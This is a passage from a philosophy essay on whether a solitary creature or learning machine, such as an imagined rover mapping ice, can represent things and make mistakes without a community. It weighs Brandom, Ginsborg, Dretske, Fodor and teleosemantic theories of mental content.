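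That seems right about arguments we have with ourselves. But the engineer is not arguing with anyone, and it cannot make the branch reach across the pit by deciding that it does. Blackburn makes the same point about Wittgenstein's diarist, who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Wittgenstein gives the entries no use, so it doesn't matter what the diarist writes. But if the diarist used them to predict when the sensation will return, because he enjoys it and wants more, his predictions would sometimes fail, and he would be foolish to think that whatever seems right to him is right.

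Kusch objects that a failed prediction is only a disappointment. He discusses a story by Grant Gillett about a boy who grows up alone on an island and dyes some of his pots red to show that they hold dried fruit. A change in his brain then stops him from seeing red properly, and he thinks he has used up all his fruit. Later he bleeds an animal, and the strange look of the blood helps him discover his mistake. According to Kusch, anyone who can reason from the colour of blood to a fault in his own eyesight must already have the concept of correctness, so the boy cannot have acquired it through this reasoning. That may be true, but it raises a question about where the boy got the concept and does not show that he lacks it.

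Some of the other imaginary castaways are less convincing. Michael Dummett's Crusoe, who has been alone since birth, finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes. Kripke would let us say that he follows rules, but only because we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him. Blackburn answers that we also use our own concepts when we judge that there is a tree on a deserted island, yet the tree does not depend on us. Norman Lillegard, whom Kusch cites, objects more persuasively that it is hard to see why this Crusoe would think of one colour on each face as a *solution*, since that is a convention of people who play with the toy.

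The engineer's case does not have this weakness, because whether a branch spans a pit is not a matter of convention. Lillegard could still say the engineer merely dropped a technique that had stopped working. But by comparing the vine with the branch and then with the pit, the engineer found out which comparison had gone wrong, and it kept the rest of its method. I would not expect that from a creature that simply tried something else after a failure.

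A defender of the community view may also say that a lifelong solitary is the wrong test, and that Crusoe can follow rules on his island because he once lived among people. Kusch notes that this is the most common form of the view. This version is more plausible, but the argument for it is weaker. If Crusoe can follow rules with nobody there to correct him, he must be relying on an ability he brought with him, and we can ask whether another creature could get that ability from evolution or from its own experience. Kusch avoids the problem by insisting that a person can follow a rule only while taking part in a group whose other members follow the same rule. Many people would give up the theory rather than accept, as he does, that he cannot follow the rule "go running in the morning" on his own, because he alone would decide whether it applied to mornings with a hangover.

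Philip Pettit's account in "The Reality of Rule-Following" (1990) allows that a person could follow a rule by comparing only her own judgments at different times. He begins with someone to whom certain things seem to belong together. When her verdict conflicts with another person's, or with her own earlier one, she assumes that something interfered with one of them, such as bad light, and tries to find out what it was. The rule she follows corresponds to how things strike her when nothing interferes.

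Pettit thinks that human beings in fact learn to follow rules together. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit 2023) proposes that training makes us sensitive to a class of things, acting jointly makes us aware of the class as such, and teaching and learning enable us to recognize that when two of us classify something differently, at least one is wrong. Pettit is surprised that anyone would prefer to think of people as "mental loners". But he could be right about how *we* came to follow rules even if the engineer's species came to do so differently.

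If the engineer recognizes its earlier measurement as a mistake, then a community is not necessary, and no argument about regularities can show otherwise. This conclusion is stronger than Blackburn's parallel supports on its own, but it depends on a description of the engineer that Brandom and Kusch would reject. I think the burden is on them to say what the engineer lacks besides a community.

### Why 42 comes after 40

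They might say that it lacks any sense of what it *ought* to do. Hannah Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, explains that sense without starting from rules. In her example, a child can recite the numbers and has picked up counting by twos from listening to others, but has never heard of adding two. After 40, she says "42". When someone suggests that she should have said "43", she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next, though she cannot say why.

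According to Ginsborg, the child takes "42" to be appropriate to what she has said so far, without recognizing any rule that makes it so. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. A parrot that has learned to say "green" may sort things by colour as well as a child does, because both are built to generalize from their training in a particular way. But the parrot does not take its answers to be appropriate.

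Ginsborg uses this idea to answer Kripke's sceptic. On her account, meaning addition by "plus" consists in being disposed to answer with the sum and to regard each such answer as appropriate given one's earlier ones. If a woman who means addition forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115, she has made a mistake, because 115 is not the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate. A disposition to give the sum would not by itself make her answer a mistake, just as a lump of salt makes no mistake when it fails to dissolve.

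Nothing in this definition refers to another person. The children in Ginsborg's example learn from adults, but she thinks their own nature explains why they go on to 42. Another child might find 43 just as natural. Ginsborg says that 43 would lack the primitive appropriateness that 42 has, and that we are entitled to trust our intuition about this. To call the second child *mistaken*, we would have to assume something more, such as that she is following the rule "add two". It is unclear what we should say about a species whose intuitions differed from ours, which is a reason for caution about the engineer.

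Ginsborg admits that she does not explain the attitude of taking something to be appropriate. Alexander Miller, in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that her middle way therefore either reduces meaning to dispositions or makes it irreducible, both of which she hoped to avoid. Miller's objection matters if we want an explanation of all content. It does not help Brandom much here, because he also starts with norms that he does not reduce to anything else. If he may begin with two people who treat each other's acts as correct, he needs a reason why Ginsborg may not begin with one person who treats her own next step as appropriate. Her proposal therefore shifts the burden to Brandom, whose argument by elimination had not ruled it out. To refute the claim that social norms are necessary for first-class intentionality, she would also have to show that a creature with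 no teachers could have this attitude.

### Truth without an "ought"

Some philosophers think the search for a source of norms is a mistake, because a belief can be true or false without anyone being obliged to do anything. A fairground ride may have a minimum height of 1.2 metres. A child who is 1.3 metres tall meets the standard but has no duty to ride, and a shorter child has done nothing wrong by being short. Hattiangadi defends this kind of view about meaning in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007). On this view, we need a further principle, such as a rule against lying, to get from "this sentence is true" to "you ought to assert it".

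Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue for a similar conclusion about thought in "Against Content Normativity" (2009). They argue that nobody could be guided by the rule that might seem to come with belief itself, which is to believe something only if it is true. To apply this rule to the belief that the pit is two metres wide, the engineer would first have to settle whether the pit is two metres wide, and once it has settled that, it already has the belief.

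If they are right, the engineer needs only a belief that is true under certain conditions. The agent does not have to be bound by anything, so it needs no one to hold it to its commitments. This would undermine the first step of Brandom's argument, that to believe something is to be committed to what follows from it.

Brandom also holds that norms determine content, which Glüer and Wikforss distinguish from the claim that content gives rise to norms. A belief might therefore impose no duties on the engineer and still owe its content to norms of some sort. Glüer and Wikforss also reject the claim that norms determine content. If a thinker has to grasp the norms in order to follow them, she must already have contentful thoughts, and if the norms need not guide her, they seem to explain nothing. Brandom would say that his implicit norms avoid this dilemma because people can follow them in practice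 before they can think about them, but Hattiangadi's example of John and Emma casts doubt on that part of his theory.

Denying that belief involves an "ought" therefore blocks one argument that belief requires a community. But opponents of Brandom still have to explain what makes the engineer's belief true when the pit has a certain width, and not when the vine has a certain smell.

### The rover's new map

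The rover is a harder case than the engineer. Its 40 earlier finds fitted both "ice" and "vapour nearby", so it was unclear which of these its map represented. A team of rovers would not obviously avoid this problem. Forty rovers could share the map and stop relying on any that sent the others to gravel, but their reactions would also be finite and fit more than one standard. We therefore cannot use this reason to rule out content in the lone rover while allowing it in the team.

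The rover may not have recognized a mistake when it found gravel. Kusch mentions ants that leave scent marks to find their way back to food, and denies that they have any sense of correct and incorrect. An ant that reaches the end of a trail and finds nothing may simply wander off. As far as the story goes, the rover did little more than that. It replaced the old entry with a new one, but unlike the engineer with its vine, it did not work out what had gone wrong.

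But suppose the rover had also revisited two other places it had marked as ice because of vapour alone, and tested its vapour sensor at one of them, while leaving alone the places where it had collected ice. It would have been using the difference between its map and the ground to find the source of the error. That would be a good reason to say that it treated the old entry as mistaken, even though no one else was there to correct it. Brandom could insist that these were still only causal transitions. But Mara's brain also went through causal transitions when she withdrew her claim that nothing bigger than a fox lived in the valley, so he would have to explain why hers amounted to more without simply pointing out that Tom was listening.

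Ginsborg's account is less favourable to the rover. Even if the rover reliably makes the right move, nothing suggests that it takes the move to be appropriate, so it seems closer to the parrot than to the child. For Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss, this may not matter, because a map can be inaccurate without having any sense of what it ought to show. A printed map of a coast, for example, becomes inaccurate when a cliff falls into the sea.

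The printed map gets its content from the people who made it and use it, but nobody drew the rover's map or reads it. To say whether its entry represented ice or only vapour, we need to know what connects the entry to one and not the other. The obvious place to look is at what causes the entry.

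## Can information and causation settle what a state is about?

Ice had caused many of the changes in the rover's map, and perhaps that made the map about ice. Theories of this kind explain content by causes or correlations, without appealing to other people. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Fred Dretske (1994) compares an explanation of thought to a recipe. A recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, and he thinks a recipe for thought likewise cannot include anyone's interpretations, "not even the attitudes and stances of others". Brandom could answer that he is not offering that kind of explanation, since he does not try to explain norms in other terms.

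*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reports that Dretske considers his first ingredient, original intentionality, as easy to find as a compass in a hardware shop. The direction of a compass needle depends on where north is, whether or not anybody looks at it.

### Information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines this kind of dependence. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

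P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that the tank contains petrol only if the probability that it does, given the gauge's reading, is 1. Background knowledge can change what information a signal carries. If a chess player knows that other pieces block all but two squares, and hears that her opponent's knight is not on one of them, the message carries the information that the knight is on the other.

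Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that the ground is cold and 0.91 probable that it is wet, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, information would be lost in copying. If a memory entry makes it 0.91 probable that a detector fired, and the firing makes ice 0.91 probable, the entry may make ice only about 0.83 probable. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

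The probabilities must also reflect laws, not coincidences. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would give the same reading if the other room were cold. This requirement helps with gerrymandering by ruling out the strangest interpretations. The rover's 40 finds fitted "ice at the first 40 sites and gravel after that", but no law connects the rover's states with the number of sites it has visited. The same vapour would have had the same effect at the first site as at the forty-first. The requirement doesn't rule out "vapour nearby", because the rover's state did depend on vapour.

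### Ice or salt

A state simpler than the map illustrates the remaining problem. Suppose the rover has a detector that shines a light on the ground and fires when the reflection is bright. Of the 1,000 patches of ground within reach, 90 are ice, 10 are white salt and 900 are gravel. The detector fires on every patch of ice and salt and never on gravel.

| What the patch is | Probability beforehand | Probability once the detector fires |
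|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Salt | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Ice or salt | 0.1 | 1 |

By Dretske's definition, the firing carries only the information that there is ice or salt, not the information that there is ice. There is still ice or salt when the rover is standing on salt, so the detector is not wrong to fire there. If we take the salt away, the firing does carry the information that there is ice, but then the detector never fires on anything else, so it still cannot be wrong. Dretske accepts this, and remarks that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

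Jerry Fodor named this difficulty the disjunction problem in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a fox in bad light and thinks "dog". We want to say she has made a mistake, but if foxes also cause that thought, a causal theory must explain why it means "dog" and not "dog or fox". A thought can also have an unwanted cause without being a mistake. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog without giving her a false belief, yet her thought is not about the question.

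The problem of distance that Davidson raised about the child and the table also arises here, because ice makes the detector fire only through light reaching a sensor. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving both problems at once "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on probabilities and causes.

Dretske might try to treat salt as a possibility that doesn't count. He already has to ignore some possibilities, such as a gauge's spring breaking, because otherwise no gauge would carry information. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty although it contains air. But he admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what we hold fixed. If an observer's purposes decide whether salt counts, the detector's content depends on observers.

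### Learning what a state is for

Dretske thinks belief requires more than information. He compares beliefs to maps. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave it the job of carrying that information, and it still means water if they put it in the wrong place. He thinks brain states acquire such jobs through learning. A child who learns what birds are from examples and corrections develops a state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that state misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

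Every lesson about water is also a lesson about something that contains oxygen, so we need to explain why a child who learns "water" doesn't acquire a state about oxygen. Dretske replies that we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen, and she will not respond. This is a good answer for oxygen, but the same test gives the wrong result for the rover, because its detector fires when we show it salt.

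Fodor made a similar objection. Suppose a child finishes her lessons about dogs and mistakes a fox for a dog the next day. A fox would have had the same effect on her during the lessons, so we could equally say that she learned "dog or fox". We might answer that her teacher meant her to learn "dog", but this relies on somebody's intentions, which the account was meant to do without. The answer also wouldn't work for the rover, which has no teacher.

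Dretske counts a wrong response as an error only after training, but it is also unclear when training ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learners use a word correctly, incorrectly and experimentally over the same period, and that people may go on learning all their lives. The rover's learning procedure never switches off, so on this version of the theory nothing it does would clearly be a mistake.

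Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) has a better account. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with a garage door that opens on a hot day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. We can also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner wired it that way because opening the door cools the house. That would be a structuring cause, which explains why one thing triggers another.

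Learning can connect an internal state to behavior without a designer. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state in its brain already indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. The food strengthens the connection between the state and pressing the lever because the state indicates the light. Dretske calls this recruiting the state as a cause of movement. The state thereby acquires the *function* of indicating the light and becomes a simple belief.

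Some evidence of this kind of recruitment comes from real nervous systems, though for a different form of conditioning. Experimenters activated one sensory neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* while shocking the slug's tail. The gill then responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock.

Now suppose the rover has a scoop, which it lowers at random at first. It does so 100 times while the detector is firing, and finds ice 90 times and salt 10 times. Its learning procedure strengthens whatever led it to collect ice, so the firing comes to control the scoop. This happens because of the 90 patches of ice, not the 10 patches of salt. The detector therefore has the function of indicating ice, and makes a mistake when it fires on salt.

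This version does not require a point at which learning ends, because we can ask at any time what has kept the rover's connection in place. It may be vague when a new connection first acquires a function, but that is a less serious problem than being unable to count any response as a mistake.

Another problem is that the firing made ice only 0.9 probable, so by Dretske's original definition it never carried the information that there was ice. Carrying that information therefore cannot be why the connection formed. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, which would allow 0.9, but Dretske would then have to answer his own three arguments against a lower threshold. Alternatively, the rover could do all its learning in a valley without salt and encounter salt only later. That would satisfy the definition, but it seems odd that only a rover trained this way could make mistakes.

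### Monarchs and viceroys

Lockery and Stich argue that functions do not settle content precisely enough. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that has eaten some monarchs learns to avoid them. It also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. A few monarchs are harmless too. On their view, the function of the state that makes the bird keep away does not settle whether it represents foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys.

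Only the foul-tasting butterflies taught the bird to stay away, so Dretske's account seems to favour the view that the bird's state represents only those. Lockery and Stich think this is too narrow. If a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a lever in the light, they think its state should represent every flash of the light, not just the flashes that led to food. But if we include everything the animal cannot tell apart, the bird's state also represents viceroys, and the bird can never be wrong about them.

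The rover's case is similar. Suppose some of the ice is too hard to scoop. The detector's function might be to indicate soft ice, ice of any kind or bright ground. Responding to salt is a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third. Dretske can say that bright ground helped to form the connection only when it was ice. That is a reasonable basis for rejecting the third reading, but it does not decide between the first two. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not produce representation, though he thinks its failure points towards a better theory. Other philosophers start from functions that come from selection or design.

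Human beliefs can be much more specific. They can depend on how a thing is described, as with Jones and the Mad Strangler, and someone can believe that a ring contains a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. Lockery and Stich doubt that Dretske's account of conditioning can explain contents this specific. Even if they are right, the account may still explain how a state can be about ice and be mistaken. That is less than a full theory of belief, but Brandom's argument implies that a solitary creature couldn't have even a state like this.

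### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he called asymmetric dependence, does without learning and functions. It asks which causal connections depend on which others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, adapted to the rover, the detector's firing means *ice* if:

1. It is a law that ice makes the detector fire.
2. Anything else that makes it fire does so only because ice does, while ice would still make it fire if the other thing did not.
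3. This dependence holds at one time and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The idea works well for the fox. Foxes make people think "dog" only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing that thought, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to recognize foxes, dogs would go on causing it.

The rover meets the first condition but fails the second, whichever of two ways we break the connection between ice and the detector. If we make the sensor unable to detect bright light, salt also stops setting off the detector, as the theory requires. But breaking the connection with salt in the same way stops ice from setting it off too, so the dependence runs in both directions. If we instead cover all the ice with dark dust, salt still sets off the detector, so salt's connection to the detector does not depend on ice's at all.

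"Bright light" fits Fodor's theory better. Ice and salt set off the detector only because bright light does, and a lamp would still set it off if ice and salt both turned dull. The firing therefore seems to mean *bright light*, so the rover makes no mistake when salt sets off the detector. More sensors might rule out this reading, but if the rover could also recognize ice by its hardness and its vapour, there might be no single connection on which all the others depended.

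Salt makes the rover lower its scoop only because ice did so during training, but the third condition rightly excludes this fact because it concerns the past. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, yet the dog's saliva does not mean "food".

The main objection to Fodor is that he doesn't explain why foxes can cause the brain state that means "dog" only because dogs can. A brain state is a physical event, and many things might cause it directly, including an electrode or a drug. Fodor can't give the obvious answer, that the state already means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, because he uses the dependence on dogs to explain why the state has that meaning. Without another explanation of the dependence, his conditions may describe some states that have content, but they do not show how any state could acquire it.

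### Dretske on machines

Dretske's theory applies more clearly to machines, though he began by denying that they understand meaning. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he discusses a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana. A state in its brain means that marijuana is present, and this state makes its tail move. But according to Dretske, the state's meaning does not explain the movement. When a person smells marijuana and wags a finger to signal it, the meaning does help to explain what she does. Dretske thinks machines are like the dog in this respect.

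Dretske uses a doorbell to show how a meaning could affect behaviour. People have learned that someone is usually at the door when it rings, and this correlation changes what the sound makes them do. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), replies that the same is true of a dog, Hasso. His owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen, and Hasso learns to go there when it rings. So if the doorbell's meaning explains people's behaviour, the meaning of Hasso's bell also explains his.

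Beckermann also doubts that meaning itself has such effects, even on people. Suppose the owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He responds to what he takes the bell to mean, and people respond to signs in the same way. Beckermann concludes that nobody would understand anything by Dretske's definition.

Both are good objections to the 1985 paper, but Dretske's 1988 theory largely avoids them. It counts the conditioned rat as having a simple belief, so it no longer draws a line between people and animals. It also explains Hasso's run by what the bell indicated while he was learning, which the owner's change of plan cannot undo.

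Beckermann himself proposes that Hasso associates the bell with a state of affairs. When it rings, Hasso may jump out of a window and come in through the garden if the kitchen door is shut, only turn round if he is already in the kitchen, or stay on the sofa if he is not hungry. The best explanation is that the bell makes him believe there is food in the kitchen. A machine could do the same if its senses normally put it into a certain state exactly when something was the case, and if it could learn to enter that state on perceiving a symbol. Beckermann sees no difficulty in principle, but his proposal relies on the word "normally", and we still have to say why the rover's encounters with salt are not among the normal cases.

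By 1993, when Dretske published *Can intelligence be artificial?*, the question was whether a machine's thoughts could explain what it does. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, quotes Dretske's requirement that "the thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing". An ordinary computer does not meet this requirement. Eight bits may instruct it to load something into memory, but they mean this only because engineers designed the computer to treat them that way. According to *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Dretske assumes that a state can govern behaviour because of its content only if the system acquired that state by interacting with its environment.

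That requirement rules out a machine whose designers supply all its responses, but not one that learns its own. So on Dretske's later view, a machine with the right learning history could have beliefs, at least of the simple kind he attributes to rats. Grzankowski draws this conclusion about machine learning, and Patrick Butlin has used Dretske's work to discuss artificial agents.

It is less clear that the machine must acquire the *state* through learning. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* suggests that engineers could install states that are not yet representations but will predictably become so once the machine is at work. For example, they could copy the first rover's connections into a second. At first, the copy's scoop would move because of what the engineers did. After a season of finding ice, the copy's own successes would help explain why the connection was still there.

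Researchers can check some of these conditions by looking inside a network. Grzankowski describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it lists of moves but no rules or picture of the board. They then found internal states that corresponded to the board. When they changed these states partway through a computation, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board, so the states evidently affected its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network seems to represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, so experiments can sometimes rule out rival accounts of what a state represents.

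*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires that the state be caused by a feature of the input, affect behaviour, and be able to misrepresent. Dretske would also ask whether training gave the state its role because of what it indicated. This is hard to answer for Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves, without a board.

### Was the rover wrong about ice?

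The rover had encountered ice at 40 sites. On Dretske's later theory, its map entry came to steer its driving because the entry had accompanied ice at those sites, and collecting ice strengthened the connection. Vapour had accompanied the entry too, but vapour without ice would not have strengthened it. So when the rover drove round the ridge and found gravel, its map had misrepresented the ground there, even though no community held it to a standard and no observer interpreted it. The entry's content was probably less precise than that of our word "ice", since nothing in the rover's history distinguishes ice from collectable ice.

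This verdict is plausible, and better than the one Fodor's theory gives. But it depends on what counted as success. If the engineers had rewarded salt instead, the same detector could have come to control the same scoop because of the 10 patches of salt, and the 90 patches of ice would have been the mistakes. The rover's own history explains why the detector controls the scoop, but the engineers chose to count ice as a success and salt as a failure.

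## Can selection or training supply a standard of correctness?

The engineers chose to reward the rover for collecting ice, but nobody decided what would count as success for a frog. Frogs still snap at small, dark things that move past them because many of the things their ancestors snapped at were food. According to *teleosemantic* theories, a history like this can give a brain signal a purpose, and with it a standard by which the signal can be wrong.

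These theories start from biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and so explains why hearts exist today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that can no longer pump is malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) stresses that this standard involves no "ought". Saying that a heart is supposed to pump blood only describes what past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them.

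### What the frog's signal means

A frog will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Whether the signal in its brain is then mistaken depends on what the signal means, and the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about that.

Millikan thinks of a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanisms that shoot out the tongue consume it. On her view, the signal's content is whatever had to be true on the past occasions when those mechanisms did their job of feeding the frog. Food had to be there, so the signal means *frog food here now*, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

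Neander starts from the system that produces the signal. Natural selection can favour a visual system only for a sensitivity that it has, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutrition. They respond to things that are small, dark and moving, so that is what the signal represents. When the frog sees a moving pellet that is small and dark, the signal is correct, although the frog gets nothing to eat. Neander's theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are not small, dark things.

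Both theories can explain why the signal is about something out in the world rather than the light reaching the frog's eye. Millikan can say that light does not feed a frog. On Neander's account, selection favoured responding to the light because doing so was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

Toads show how much depends on the choice of content. Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* describes cells in the toad's brain that normally fire rapidly when something long and thin moves lengthwise, as a worm does.

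| What makes the cells fire | If they represent food | If they represent something worm-like |
|---|---|---|
| A crawling worm | Correct | Correct |
| A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise | Mistaken | Correct |
| A stunned cricket moving sideways past a brain-damaged toad | Correct | Mistaken |

Millikan's and Neander's theories both have awkward consequences. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Neander can say, more plausibly,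 that it means *red*. But Millikan asks how a tortoise could represent anything as food if representations had to be about their causes, since nutrition is invisible. Neander's theory also covers only perception, and she would need a further account of thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow does not cause them.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that no proposed solution to the frog problem has convinced the field. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than the problem Brandom raised about regularities, which is that any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules. The frog problem has only a few serious candidate answers, and on each of them a frog with no community can get something wrong.

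Selection can also set a standard for cases that have never come up. A honeybee that has found nectar dances at an angle to the vertical that matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, recalls Millikan's point that if no bee had ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, the first such dance would still mean that the nectar lay in that direction. Past dances also fit a rule on which the two angles match except at 42.5 degrees, which means 5 degrees. But past dances led bees to nectar because the angles matched, and the exception plays no part in that explanation. A sceptic could ask why we should prefer the simpler explanation, but the same question arises for explanations in any field, including physics.

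### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics starts from an outcome that a system produces *robustly*, meaning in response to different inputs and under different conditions. For example, a monkey robustly gets a grape if it can do so from many positions, even when something disturbs its arm.

A history must also explain why the system produces the outcome. The outcome may have helped the creature's ancestors reproduce, led to feedback that the system learned from, or helped an individual organism stay alive. Earlier teleosemantic theories appealed to reproduction and learning, and Shea adds staying alive. He calls an outcome a *task function* if the system produces it robustly and it has a history of one of these kinds. He also counts outcomes that a designer intended, but sets these aside when explaining original intentionality because they depend on the designer's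 mind.

Finally, something inside the system must be related to the world in a way that helps the system perform the task. The relation may be a correlation, in which an inner state changes the probability of some condition, or a structural correspondence, in which relations between inner states mirror relations between things, as on a map. The correlation does not have to give the condition a probability of 1, as Dretske's original definition of information required.

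An inner state correlates with many things, and its content is whichever of them most directly explains how the system performs its task. The frog's signal correlates with small black things, but this explains how the frog feeds itself only if we add that small black things are often nutritious. Its correlation with nutritious flying things explains this without the added fact. Shea agrees with Millikan on this point.

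### A network that sorts blocks

Shea applies the account to ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992 that learns to sort objects into categories. Suppose its trainers give it eight wooden blocks, of which four belong in box A and four in box B. Its input nodes respond to features such as brightness and size. These feed a hidden layer, in which each node comes to respond to one particular block, and the hidden nodes feed output nodes that determine the box. During training, feedback replaces connections that put blocks in the wrong box and preserves those that put them in the right one. The account then works as follows:

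1. We identify the task. The trained network reliably puts A blocks in box A, and it does so because of past feedback, so this is a task function.
2. We list what a hidden node correlates with. When the node for block 1 fires, it is more likely that certain input nodes are active, that something with block 1's appearance is present, that block 1 itself is present, that an A block is present, and that something is about to go into box A.
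3. We look for the set of correlations that best explains how the whole network does its job. The network goes from features to a particular block, and from that block to a category. If we said that the hidden node represented category A, we would leave out the middle step.
4. We assign the contents. The input nodes represent features, the hidden node represents block 1, and the output node represents category A.

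If the hidden node for block 1 fires in response to block 5, which belongs in box B, the block goes into the wrong box. The node has misrepresented block 5 as block 1, and the misrepresentation explains the failure.

Shea suggests testing for content by asking which correlation would most improve the network's performance if strengthened. Suppose the node for block 1 fires 90 times at block 1, 6 times at block 2, which also belongs in box A, and 4 times at block 5. The network then sorts 96 of the 100 blocks correctly. It would sort all 100 correctly if the node fired only at block 1, or if it fired only at A blocks. The test therefore does not distinguish between the two contents, and the choice depends on the third step.

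Dennett could object that the best explanation depends on who is explaining. Shea replies that he means causal explanation, and that leaving out the middle step gets the causes wrong. This seems right for ALCOVE, whose layers anyone can inspect. The account also has the welcome result that a network can be wrong without failing at its task. When the node fires at block 2, the network makes a mistake even though the block goes into the right box.

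### Swampman

Teleosemantic theories make content depend on history, as did Donald Davidson's own view. In 1987, Davidson raised a problem for his view by describing a creature with no history. By chance, particles in a swamp form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states are not about anything.

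Machines have no biological ancestors, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that it will be hard to explain how artificial systems represent anything with theories based only on evolution.

Some defenders of teleosemantics reject the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Millikan and Neander argue that a Swampman with thoughts may be impossible even though we can imagine one, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that was not H2O even though no such water was possible. David Papineau responds to the Swampman objection by saying that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen.

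Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998) gives a better reason to think that history matters. Suppose a man has a heart attack, and at that moment an accidental copy of him appears, also clutching its chest. The man's heart is failing, but nothing is wrong with the copy's "heart", because nothing has settled what it is supposed to do. Even so, Lalor thinks the copy's states soon come to be about things, for example once it follows a fly with its eyes and tries to wave it away.

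Shea draws a similar conclusion from two imagined monkeys that come into existence by accident. One reaches for grapes and gets them, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. After a while, the first monkey reaches as it does partly because reaching that way has fed it, so a miss now counts as a failure. Shea accepts that neither monkey's states have content at first, but avoids the much stranger claim that a creature without ancestors could learn all its life and never represent anything.

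An accidental copy of the rover would also have no content when it first drove round the ridge, because nothing in its history would settle whether it was looking for gravel or something else. This is easier to accept than the claim that Swampman has no thoughts. Shea does not make that claim, because his theory is about states simpler than beliefs and conscious thoughts, and he allows that a human Swampman might have beliefs and conscious thoughts from the start.

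### Borrowed purposes

The real rover has a history, but its engineers arranged that history. Perhaps the content of its map derives from them, just as the content of the coin detector in Dennett's drinks machine derives from the machine's owners.

Dennett tells a story that makes it harder to maintain that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a giant robot to carry you in a hibernation capsule until 2401, find energy and avoid danger. You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Over four centuries it may form alliances with other robots and take up projects that you would have hated. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, all its plans must still get their meaning from you. But Richard Dawkins describes living things, including people, as survival machines for their genes. If serving another's purposes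 makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours seems to be derived too.

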